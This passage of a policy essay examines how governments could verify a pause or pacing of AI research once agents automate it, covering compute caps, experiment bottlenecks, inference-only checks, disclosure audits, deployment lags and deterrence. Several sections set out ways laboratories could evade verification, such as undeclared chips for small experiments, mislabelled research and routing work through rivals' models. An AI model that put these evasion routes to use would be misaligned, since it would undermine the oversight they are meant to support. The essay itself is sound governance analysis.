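| Exact replay | A demonstration on Qwen3-4B, a small open model | Efficient software for frontier models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Proofs for models with 13 billion weights | Proofs of the exact arithmetic that chips perform |
| Isolated replay rooms | Similar equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads | A working version for AI |
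| AI auditors | Clio and research prototypes | Evidence that they withstand deliberate deception |

Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration of their device in a few months. It would then need testing by people paid to break it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a writer who says he is not an expert, concludes that the tools are not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that the data centres could reopen once the new tools were ready.

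## Whether the experiments give automated research away

An agent can order an experiment with a 120-byte command, but the experiment still has to run on chips somewhere. A supporter of compute-based verification can therefore argue that capping experiment compute would also cap research, however many agents a laboratory used, and that a government would not need to know what any inference was for. Agents may think on serving hardware, where nobody can tell them from customers' agents, but they must also test their ideas. Many of these tests are training runs, which inspectors can detect by their power draw or network traffic.

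Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the reasoning behind this view before arguing against it. Machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers have to run experiments to know what works. Agents can plan experiments better, but once the plans are as good as possible, adding more agents achieves little. Ideas also get harder to find, so each discovery takes more experiments than the last, and progress slows if compute is fixed.

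### Whether research labour can replace experiments

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, applied it to AI research with a standard formula:

research effort = [γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where compute means experiment compute and γ is the weight it carries. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can keep raising its research effort by adding labour alone. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour runs into a ceiling. At 0, they work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

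Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then repeated the calculation, counting experiments instead of operations. A useful experiment may have to be close in size to the best current models, and those models kept growing, so the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Yet wages still fell as a share of research spending. If companies could easily have replaced experiments with people, that share would have risen. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory does not allow a negative σ, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and labour nearly perfect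 complements.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only one reported figure for research compute, a third of OpenAI's training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the lower estimate badly wrong. The higher estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the complements side of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently. They also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025, so the data cover only human researchers.

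Forethought doubts that near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size over ten years. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed. Forethought also objects to using estimates of σ from other industries. One estimate for US manufacturing is about 0.7. With equal weights on the two inputs, that would mean an unlimited number of perfect researchers using today's compute could speed up AI software progress only about sixfold. Forethought finds this implausibly low, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every layer of the software.

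It estimates that σ most likely lies between about 0.83 and 1, where compute starts to limit progress only after very large gains. It gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which less than a year of algorithmic improvements alone has the same effect as multiplying training compute by at least 100,000.

The formula can also show what a cap would do. Suppose that agents multiply a laboratory's research labour by 100 while an agreement cuts its experiment compute to a tenth. With equal weights, and research effort before the change set at 1, it gives:

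| Assumed σ | Where the figure comes from | Labour × 100, same compute | Labour × 100, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, counting operations | 35 | 33 |
| 0.83 | Low end of Forethought's range | 6 | 1 |
| 0.71 | US manufacturing | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting near-frontier experiments | 1 | 0.1 |

If the highest figure is right, the cap achieves almost nothing. At 0.83, the cap offsets what the agents add, so research continues at about the pace people managed without them. Only the bottom row fully supports the claim that capping experiments caps research. The table's results are rough illustrations, and agents that duplicate one another's work would add less than it suggests.

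The evidence from 2026 has not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiments, inference and training as three separate places where a compute shortage could hold back research, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the experiment bottleneck out of its model. Both still cite Whitfill and Wu on the question.

Sherburn's TasteVal is closer to a direct measurement because it tests how much compute good judgement saves. If the best model's advantage over human experts keeps doubling every three months, then in a little over six months better choice of experiments would make up for a tenfold cut in compute, though the margin of error is wide.

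### How much laboratories spend on experiments

An inspector who wanted to use experiment compute as evidence of research would need to know how much of it is normal, and the public figures do not help much. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, but these totals do not separate experiments from inference. AI 2027 gives separate figures for experiments and agents, but they are part of a scenario. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) includes an illustrative disclosure in which 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to customers. Its definition of capabilities compute includes both experiments and the agents' inference.

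Even a reliable figure would show only that a laboratory was doing research, not whether agents were doing it, since human researchers run experiments too. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for human-designed and AI-designed experiments. But an experiment can look the same on the chips whoever designed it, so the comparison would have to come from the laboratory's own records.

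### What past discoveries needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The innovations went into two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

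About half the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Barnett, who works at MIRI and favours restrictions, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His figures cover only published work on pretraining. They leave out failed experiments, which papers seldom report, and much of the later testing of whether an idea works in larger models. But the researchers he studied were not trying to save compute, and under a cap they would have run smaller tests and stopped the unpromising ones sooner.

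The trend is more encouraging for supporters of caps. The number of operations behind innovations that needed significant compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett projects that the median will reach 10²⁴ by 2028, on hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. At the speed implied by Lucid Computing's figures, a single rack of 72 GB200 chips would take 40 days to perform that many operations. But the total covers all the experiments behind one innovation, so each run could still stay well below a threshold of 10²⁴.

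A fixed cap on experiment compute also restricts research less over time. Barnett cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a laboratory cut to a tenth of its experiment compute could run as many experiments at the old level of capability as before after about two years. During a pause on large training runs, frontier capabilities would advance much less than usual in that time, so the laboratory would have less need for larger experiments.

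### Research that needs large training runs

Some questions concern what happens at scale, and small models cannot fully answer them. In 2022, DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find out how a developer should divide a training budget between a larger model and more text. It then tested the answer on a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text, which took

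6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.4 × 10¹² ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

One GB200 rack could now do that in about 23 days, but answering the same question about today's models requires much larger tests. A test with 1% of the compute in Lucid Computing's example of a frontier run would take one rack more than a year, or 440 racks about a day. To finish in reasonable time, the laboratory would have to link many racks, which produces the traffic between them and the rhythmic power use that inspectors can look for.

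Agents that depend on such tests are exposed to verification, and a cap on traffic between racks would slow them. A laboratory could still try to extrapolate from smaller runs, and Forethought expects agents to become better at this. The less reliable the extrapolation, the more ideas would need to be tested in a large run.

### Research that needs many small runs

The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from experiments on one eight-chip machine that used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by Barnett's estimate. At full speed, a GB200 rack could perform that many operations in under two and a half minutes. Each agent in Epoch AI's InnovationEval had 3,000 GPU-hours, which is 42 hours on a rack of 72 chips.

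No threshold in use today would catch runs of this size, and they would be hard to find in a large site's power draw. Sensors on individual chips could detect them, which would be enough to show a violation if the rule banned all training on those chips. If the rule permitted small runs, the experiments would be legal, and the inspector would have to find out what they were for, as with inference.

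A laboratory might also move the small runs to undeclared compute and keep its agents on the declared serving hardware. The agents only need to send commands and receive test scores, so the hidden chips could be anywhere with a network connection. One undeclared server with eight H100s would be enough for many individual discoveries.

It would not be enough for a large workforce, however. If each of ten thousand agents ran one set of tests a day the size of the Transformer paper's, they would need

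10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (2.9 × 10¹⁷ × 86,400) ≈ 16 racks.

FlashAttention, a faster way for chips to calculate attention, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to develop. If the agents ran one such set of tests a day, they would need about 250 racks for the tests, compared with only three to 34 for their thinking. Hiding 250 racks is much harder than hiding a server, so small experiments may well expose a very large research programme even if no single experiment stands out. At a declared site with 1,500 racks, though, the 16 racks would be about 1% of the total.

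### Research that needs almost no training

A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list took a negligible number of operations. Several of them do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a developer can check the result without training a whole model. One example is ZeRO, which splits the memory of a training run across chips. Its tests needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, but only for short trials. Those trials still included some training steps, which a sensor on the chip might detect.

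Even those steps are unnecessary when the goal is faster inference. A developer can test a new version of the serving software by comparing its answers with the old version's and timing both. FlashAttention speeds up both training and inference and gives the same results as ordinary attention, so most of the training done during its development served to demonstrate its benefits. This kind of work lets a fixed set of chips run more agents. But Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the complex coding tasks in this field.

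Improving agent software works similarly. A developer can change the scaffolding of a coding agent such as Claude Code, run the same model on a set of tasks and count how many it completes. During this test, the chips only run coding agents.

Generating data requires no training until a laboratory uses the data. An employee of a frontier company told the CSET workshop that he was using internal AI tools to make around a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring for training future models. According to Toner and colleagues, this was far more than he could have made alone. They also describe how companies use language models as judges on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions, which is done entirely through inference.

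Theoretical research can need even less compute for experiments. AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind presented in 2025, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. Anyone can check the result with algebra. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve also found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%.

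Forethought argues that a bottleneck stops progress only if it blocks every route to better AI. A laboratory short of experiment compute would move its agents to work that needs less of it. It is unclear how much progress this would allow, because the gains from better software around an unchanged model may run out. But a cap on experiments would push research towards the kinds inspectors are least able to see.

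### The software overhang

Some of this work is useful immediately. Faster serving software and better agent tools work with existing models, so a laboratory can use them during a training pause to run more research. It can't use new training methods, data or environments until training resumes.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls the stored results a "software overhang". If an agreement only delays training runs while software research continues, unused progress builds up, and capabilities could jump when a regulator approves a run. Lifland adds that China could steal the stored methods, or they could spread to other developers in the meantime.

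The threefold annual improvement that Barnett cites gives an idea of the size. After a two-year pause in which research continued at its old pace, a laboratory could train a model on the same chips as before and get the performance that would once have taken

3² = 9 times the compute.

If automated research doubled the pace, the figure would be 3⁴ = 81. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would then permit a model that would have needed 8.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the pause. If the pause instead halved the pace, because researchers could not run their experiments, the figure would be 3.

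The real jump would probably be smaller at first. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and the laboratory would have to spend its first weeks or months of training finding out which. A strict ban on experiments would make this worse, because more of its ideas would be untested. The laboratory would still have its generated data, its environments, and many agents to fix whatever failed.

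The overhang also makes it harder to judge whether a pause is working. Inspectors could correctly report for two years that no laboratory had trained a new model, even if by then a much more capable model was only one training run away.

### The case for checking only inference

The available tools nevertheless come closest to being able to verify a pause on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, defines inference-only verification as showing that monitored compute runs only inference, and only from permitted models. Inspectors would replay samples or check cryptographic proofs, and would need other measures to account for undeclared compute. Training verification would instead check that training stays within agreed limits. Lui considers this arguably more technically demanding, but it would let some training continue. She notes that the policy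 plan AI 2040 proposes starting with inference-only checks and adding verified training later.

This order makes sense, because inference is easier to replay than training. Some of the companies that would have to comply are also working on the tools. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on cryptographic proofs of which model produced a response, and suggests they could help check compliance with pacing rules. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo Design, which tested the memory wipes, gives "only being used for inference and not training" as an example of a provable claim.

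A treaty would cost much less if data centres could keep serving customers under inspection, and David (in Somerville) thinks the lower cost would make a treaty more likely.

An inference-only rule would also expose small experiments better than a compute threshold would, because any training on a monitored chip would violate the rule. The table shows what each rule could reveal if the detectors worked as well at real sites as they have in tests and simulations.

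| What the research needs | Rule with a training threshold | Rule that allows only inference |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Exposed | Exposed |
| Many small training runs | Mostly legal, so research looks like any other permitted training | Exposed on monitored chips, missed on undeclared ones |
| Almost no training | Not exposed | Not exposed, apart from short tests of training software |

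On 1 December 2026, Lui cautioned against committing all or most technical and political effort to inference-only verification. She does not call it useless or propose going straight to training verification. The bottom row of the table and the software overhang are both good reasons for her caution. The rule also depends on finding undeclared compute, since small experiments need so little compute.

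Training verification would not remove these problems. It could let safety researchers train small models, but a laboratory could then hide other small experiments among theirs. Under either rule, a laboratory could pass every inspection while ten thousand agents spent two years writing faster serving software, building better agent tools and producing data for its next model.

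## Rules that need the distinction and rules that do without it

A government that wants to slow automated research can make companies report what they use their inference for, or it can write rules that apply whatever the inference is for. Reporting rules can avoid burdening customers, but checking them depends on evidence from inside the company. Outsiders can more easily check rules that apply to all inference, but most of those rules burden customers more.

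### Accounting for every chip-hour

Under a verified compute allocation disclosure, a company regularly reports how it divides its compute among customers, safety research and other AI research, and an outside auditor checks the report. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, argues that nearly every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs such disclosures, including rules that do not mention compute. Without them, a company could obey the rule on the chips that auditors watch and break it on the rest.

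Under Dean and Larsen's procedure, the company logs every job on its chips as research and development (R&D), external inference, internal inference, or monitoring (models checking for misuse). Each entry records who ran the job, when, on what kind of chip, and for how many GPU-hours. Inference entries also record the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output feeds into training.

The links between entries matter most for automated research. An experiment's entry names the agent that started it, and an agent's entry lists the experiments it launched. The log would therefore still show a 120-byte command that is small enough to pass under any bandwidth cap.

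The company then converts the GPU-hours to a common unit, because an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one. AI classifiers and staff sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its hardware stood idle. It might publish the result every two weeks. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a company before and after it moves compute away from research:

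| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the output later used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, though they have little confidence in any single detail of the proposal.

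An auditor can begin with a check that has nothing to do with purpose, which is whether the log accounts for all the chips. A company with 10,000 racks of 72 chips has, in two weeks,

10,000 × 72 × 24 × 14 ≈ 242 million chip-hours.

If the log and the idle time add up to only 230 million, the company has to explain the other 12 million. This check catches jobs the company left out of the log, but not research logged under the wrong heading or chips the auditor doesn't know about. Lifland treats hidden chips as a separate thing to verify.

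Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure would withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, it is 600 racks in this example. At the output per rack used earlier, 600 racks could run about 2.1 million agents with typical coding requests, or 180,000 with very long histories. A company that reported 15% might be using 21%, so the cap would be weaker but still useful. But a separate programme of ten thousand agents, which needs three to 34 racks for inference, would be far too small for the audit to find by arithmetic alone.

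The auditor would have to find it through the log's contents, or through staff interviews and employee-level access to the company. Dean and Larsen would also make lying riskier. Each report would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classed as other R&D, and the company would eventually publish the figures alongside its financial disclosures, where false statements carry legal liability. A chief executive who had to sign such a report would have good reason to check whether it was true.

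### A minimum share for customers

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that companies use at least 70% of their compute on inference for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money from their existing models, and the rule would limit the compute available for research without anyone having to define research.

An auditor would have to establish the company's total compute, how much of it served outsiders, and what happened to the output afterwards. Output served to outsiders can return to the company through contractors who sell the results back or through training on customers' sessions. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. Both promises concern how text is later used, so the auditor would have to check contracts and training datasets as well as chips.

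Lifland also points out that a company can do its research with a competitor's model. The competitor would correctly record this as external inference. If two laboratories did this for each other, both could meet the minimum while doing more research than the rule was meant to allow.

A percentage also loosens as companies grow. Suppose that a company's compute increases 2.6-fold in a year, the growth in compute capacity that Epoch AI estimated. The 30% it may keep for itself then equals

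0.30 × 2.6 = 0.78,

or 78% of its compute a year earlier. The company in Dean and Larsen's illustration used 64% for capabilities R&D before any restriction, so it could comply with the minimum and still do more research than before. The AI Futures Project would close most of this gap by reserving another 25% for safety research, which would leave only 5% for capabilities.

If the minimum share of compute for serving customers is set at 100%, the rule becomes a pause, and any chip not serving customers has to stand idle. Auditors would no longer have to identify which internal work was research, but they would still have to tell internal work from external. Even then, according to the AI Futures Project, a company could weaken the pause by generating its training data before it began, and its human engineers could go on making inference more efficient.

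### Keeping new models out of research

Another approach lets laboratories do as much research as they like but bars them from using their newest models for it. The AI Futures Project suggests that only models trained at least nine months earlier should conduct or assist AI research. Laboratories would then have to wait before using each generation to help build the next.

Anthropic's chief executive proposes a milder version in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable but asks for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is adopting 14 days and may lengthen the period.

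Sherburn's test of research judgement gives a rough sense of the difference. If scores double every three months and the best model scores 2.3, a model nine months older would score

2.3 ÷ 2³ ≈ 0.3,

well below a human expert's 1, so a laboratory would do better to let its people choose the experiments. A model two weeks older would score about 2.1, and the laboratory would hardly notice. Even the nine-month rule only postpones the effect, because nine months later the laboratory may use the model that scored 2.3.

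Forecasts of the delay are correspondingly modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently support each other.

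To enforce a waiting period, auditors must know when each model finished training and whether any of its work counts as AI research. Replay could confirm which model ran. But if customers get the new model immediately, it can legally run on the serving hardware, so auditors must still determine what each session is for. The AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to judge this from the model's activity. Contractors and outside accounts would remain a loophole here too.

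Companies could also dispute what counts as a new model. They improve their models in small steps, and Lifland's projections assume that the wait applies to every step, which he considers generous. If it applied only to models with significantly greater capabilities, a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small updates.

Whatever the length of the delay, the rule would have laboratories release a model to the public before using it for their own research. This would make it harder for research to accelerate in secret, as Toner and colleagues feared it might.

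### What counts as capabilities research

A cap on research compute and a waiting period both require someone to decide which work makes AI more capable. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. This includes compute for experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running internal inference to support any of these. They concede that a crisp definition is difficult and that many edge cases exist. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot achieve large capability gains with compute that the definition excludes.

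The distinction is hard to draw partly because one piece of work can have several effects. Researchers who wanted models to follow human intentions did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. The method also made chatbots good enough to sell. Faster serving software lowers prices for customers and also lets the laboratory run more research agents. Dean and Larsen's definition would probably count both as capabilities work. A narrower definition might exempt them, but companies would then have a reason to describe as much of their research as possible in terms that qualify for the exemption.

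AI assistance also comes in degrees. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says that AI companies have for years used models to make their chips' arithmetic more efficient and to write code for filtering data. A model that builds its successor without human involvement would be at the other extreme. Today's agents, which write most of the code while people choose the problems, fall in between. A rule against all assistance would ban tools that programmers have relied on for years. If the rule banned only full autonomy, a company could comply by having someone approve every proposal without reading it.

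A regulator would also know much less about the work than the company does. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and doubts that a regulator could separate them. It proposes requiring the company to publish its safety research instead. A company that passed off capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. The share of compute required for safety research would start at about 5%, low enough that misuse would do little harm, and rise to perhaps 25% if the rule worked.

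Researchers who must publish their work may avoid testing their methods on the company's real production code, because they would then have to reveal it. The AI Futures Project would allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's architecture. Auditors would have to rule on further exceptions case by case, which would require some of the judgement that publication was supposed to replace.

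IFP would instead start with a list of the automated research activities most likely to pose severe risks. A short list is easier to apply than a general definition, but agents could move to productive work that nobody had thought to list.

### Counting chips and closing sites

Governments can avoid having to distinguish research from commercial use by limiting total compute. Inspectors would need to know how many chips a company has and how fast they are, but could ignore what runs on them. The cap would, however, limit commercial use as well as research.

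The company would still decide what to cut. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, customers receive about a fifth of the compute before any restriction, so a company that had to give up a fifth of its chips could stop serving customers and keep all of its research running. It would more likely cut both, because it would otherwise lose its revenue, but the cap does not protect customers. A start-up or hospital that depended on the service would face higher prices or waiting lists because of research it had no part in.

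A fixed cap also allows more agents every year. If the growth rates that Epoch AI estimated continued, each unit of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents after a year:

4.6 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.8.

To keep the number of agents constant, governments would have to lower the cap by about 43% a year. Customers would also get more out of each chip, so they might not notice the cut. But a falling cap would be hard to defend in public after a first year without an accident.

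A rule that cuts only research and leaves customers' present service untouched still harms them, because they wait longer for better models. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares this harm with that of reduced service in an economic model of a laboratory that needs extra compute for safety research. If customers would gain enough from a finished frontier model, losing some service now harms them less than a delay to capabilities research. If they would gain less, taking compute from research as well becomes worthwhile. The result depends on how one values the services.

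**Shutdown** is the easiest rule to verify, because satellites can detect the heat from a working data centre, but it is also the most disruptive to follow. The AI Futures Project expects that unprepared countries might each have to switch off the large majority of their GPUs for a time, because they could not set up anything more precise quickly enough. Customers would lose translation, programming help and medical tools along with the research agents. Only undeclared chips would escape the rule, but the few racks needed to run ten thousand agents are easier to hide than a whole data centre.

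### Older models for everyone

A waiting period on new models is much easier to check if it covers customers' use as well as the company's own. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026, on the forum LessWrong) distinguishes lags that apply only to internal use from "uniform" lags that apply to both internal and external use. Under a uniform lag, monitored chips would run only models on an approved list, each at least, say, nine months old. Inspectors could replay samples of the chips' work without having to determine whether it was done for the company or for customers.

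Every customer would then be nine months behind. This would be a small loss for someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters, but a larger one for a hospital waiting for a model that makes fewer mistakes, or a company that needs the newest model to find security holes before attackers do. Laboratories would earn less from each new model, because they would have paid for the training long before they could sell the result.

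Under a uniform lag, research would continue on the approved models, so the lag would make agents less capable without limiting their number. elifland and romeo consider compute caps about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later, when each new model would otherwise speed up the next by a larger amount. Combining them would again require a definition of research, unless the cap applied to total compute.

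### MIRI's proposed agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further than any of these. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The coalition would locate existing chips, and any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips.

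For training, this avoids the question of purpose, because a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would break the rule whether its developer wanted a better chatbot or a better research agent. The thresholds are strict enough that nobody could train DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B again. MIRI estimates that they took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, respectively.

The agreement still faces the question for research, because it also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification. MIRI would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and argues that enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Automated research weakens that argument. If agents do most of the work, a few people could direct a large programme, and inspectors might interview every known expert without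 meeting any of the people in charge.

Small clusters present a similar problem. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They could repeat the Transformer experiments in under two hours and would take about 18 days to reach the 10²² FLOP threshold for monitoring training. They could also run hundreds of research agents. Agents do not need fast links to one another, so a project could run more of them by using many such clusters.

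MIRI acknowledges that if AI can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training, and that controls on inference would be more invasive than those in its draft agreement. It published the draft in November 2025 and hoped to stop development before AI reached that point. Agents now supply more working hours than people do in OpenAI's research organisation, so an agreement signed today might have to include the controls that the draft left out.

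Existing AI services and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would continue, but users would go without better general models, possibly for decades. A university with 20 H100s in a basement would have to move them to a monitored site or sell some. MIRI also acknowledges that governments could misuse the monitoring, inspections could leak sensitive information, the US would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would bear costs. It accepts these drawbacks because it thinks the alternative could end in human extinction. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely would find these terms very hard to accept.

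### What a rival state could act on

An agreement gives the parties time to investigate, while a state without one has to decide how to respond to whatever its satellites and spies find. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence for this situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and in the extreme case with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each side would refrain from making such a bid.

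One of the dangers Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want to deter is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. The trigger would thus be automated research itself, which a state would have to recognise from outside. Their proposal relies heavily on espionage for this.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that this is enough. His *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states watching chips and data centres could miss a breakthrough in algorithms, or attack because they mistook harmless work for a bid for dominance. David Abecassis, who later co-wrote MIRI's agreement, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs red lines that are clearer and come earlier than a recursion. Automated research makes the problem worse than either describes, because the evidence looks like ordinary commerce even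 to an observer with access to the chips.

Suppose nevertheless that a state had a good test for the purpose of inference. It examines 10,000 racks, of which 100 do AI research. The test detects 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

research racks flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

innocent racks flagged = 9,900 × 0.01 = 99

The test flags 194 racks, and just over half of them are innocent. Innocent racks outnumber guilty ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces about as many false alarms as correct flags. Small changes in the assumptions make the result worse.

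| Racks doing research | False-alarm rate | Research racks flagged | Innocent racks flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 10 | 1% | about 10 | about 100 | 91% |
| 0 | 2% | 0 | 200 | 100% |

Ten racks would be enough to run tens of thousands of agents making typical coding requests. The bottom row is perhaps the most worrying for a state that counts flags. It shows a site that does no research but produces more flags than a site with 100 research racks, because the test wrongly flags its customers' work slightly more often.

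Testing the flagged racks again would help a great deal if the errors were random, since about 90 of the 95 research racks would fail a second time but only one of the 99 innocent ones. But the errors would probably not be random, because a rack flagged for a university's machine-learning research would fail again for the same reason. Nobody has yet shown a test for purpose that comes near 95%, and the detectors with such figures recognise training.

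*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical indicators. It recommends that both parties learn in advance what causes false alarms and agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures to establish whether the cause was error or malice. Under an agreement, a party could respond to a flagged rack by requesting transcripts. A state that relied on espionage could hardly make that request without revealing how it knew which racks to ask about.

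### Purpose or capacity

A state could instead set its trigger on capacity and threaten to act if a rival's sites exceeded a certain number of chips. It could check this by satellite. The estimate for Colossus 2 came from counting chillers, and an error of 10 or 20% in such a count would matter only near the threshold. The rival would also know the threshold and could stay below it, as deterrence requires.

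Capacity triggers fail in a different way, because an accurate count of chips can still give the wrong answer about the threat. By the estimates used earlier, ten thousand agents need at most 34 racks to run and perhaps another 250 for their experiments. A threshold of 300 racks would catch that programme if it had a site to itself, but it would also catch any commercial data centre the size of Colossus 2, which the same estimates put at about 1,500 racks. A threshold high enough to exempt commercial data centres would leave room for several such programmes at every permitted site.

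| | Trigger set on purpose | Trigger set on capacity |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must establish | That inference serves AI research | How many chips a rival has |
| Main evidence | Spies, insiders, company records | Satellites, power use, chip sales |
| Likely mistake | Acting against a commercial site because of a false alarm | Acting against a commercial site because it is large |
| What a rival can do to stay safe | Prove what its inference is for | Build less |

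A compute limit would also affect the United States and China unevenly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. If both countries had to stay at China's present level, the United States would have to switch off eight-ninths of its compute. If each cut its compute by half, the ratio would remain nine to one, and China would be agreeing to a permanent disadvantage.

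### How pacing looks from China

Some prominent Chinese scientists have supported the general idea of holding AI back when it becomes dangerous. Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and Lan Xue joined Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), which asked governments to be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. The Chinese government's public emphasis has been different. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 discusses development and wider access to AI at length, alongside safety.

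Official cooperation between the United States and China has so far dealt more with accidents than with the pace of AI development. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. His plan combines coordination with continued export controls on chips, which a Chinese official could reasonably read as an offer to slow down together while China stays behind.

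American advocates hope that if the United States slowed AI development, other countries would too. The AI Futures Project thinks China might, because it also wants AI development to go safely, and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. MIRI estimated around six months for the nearest Chinese company. These are American guesses about Chinese decisions, and even a sympathetic Chinese government would want to know whether the US slowdown was real.

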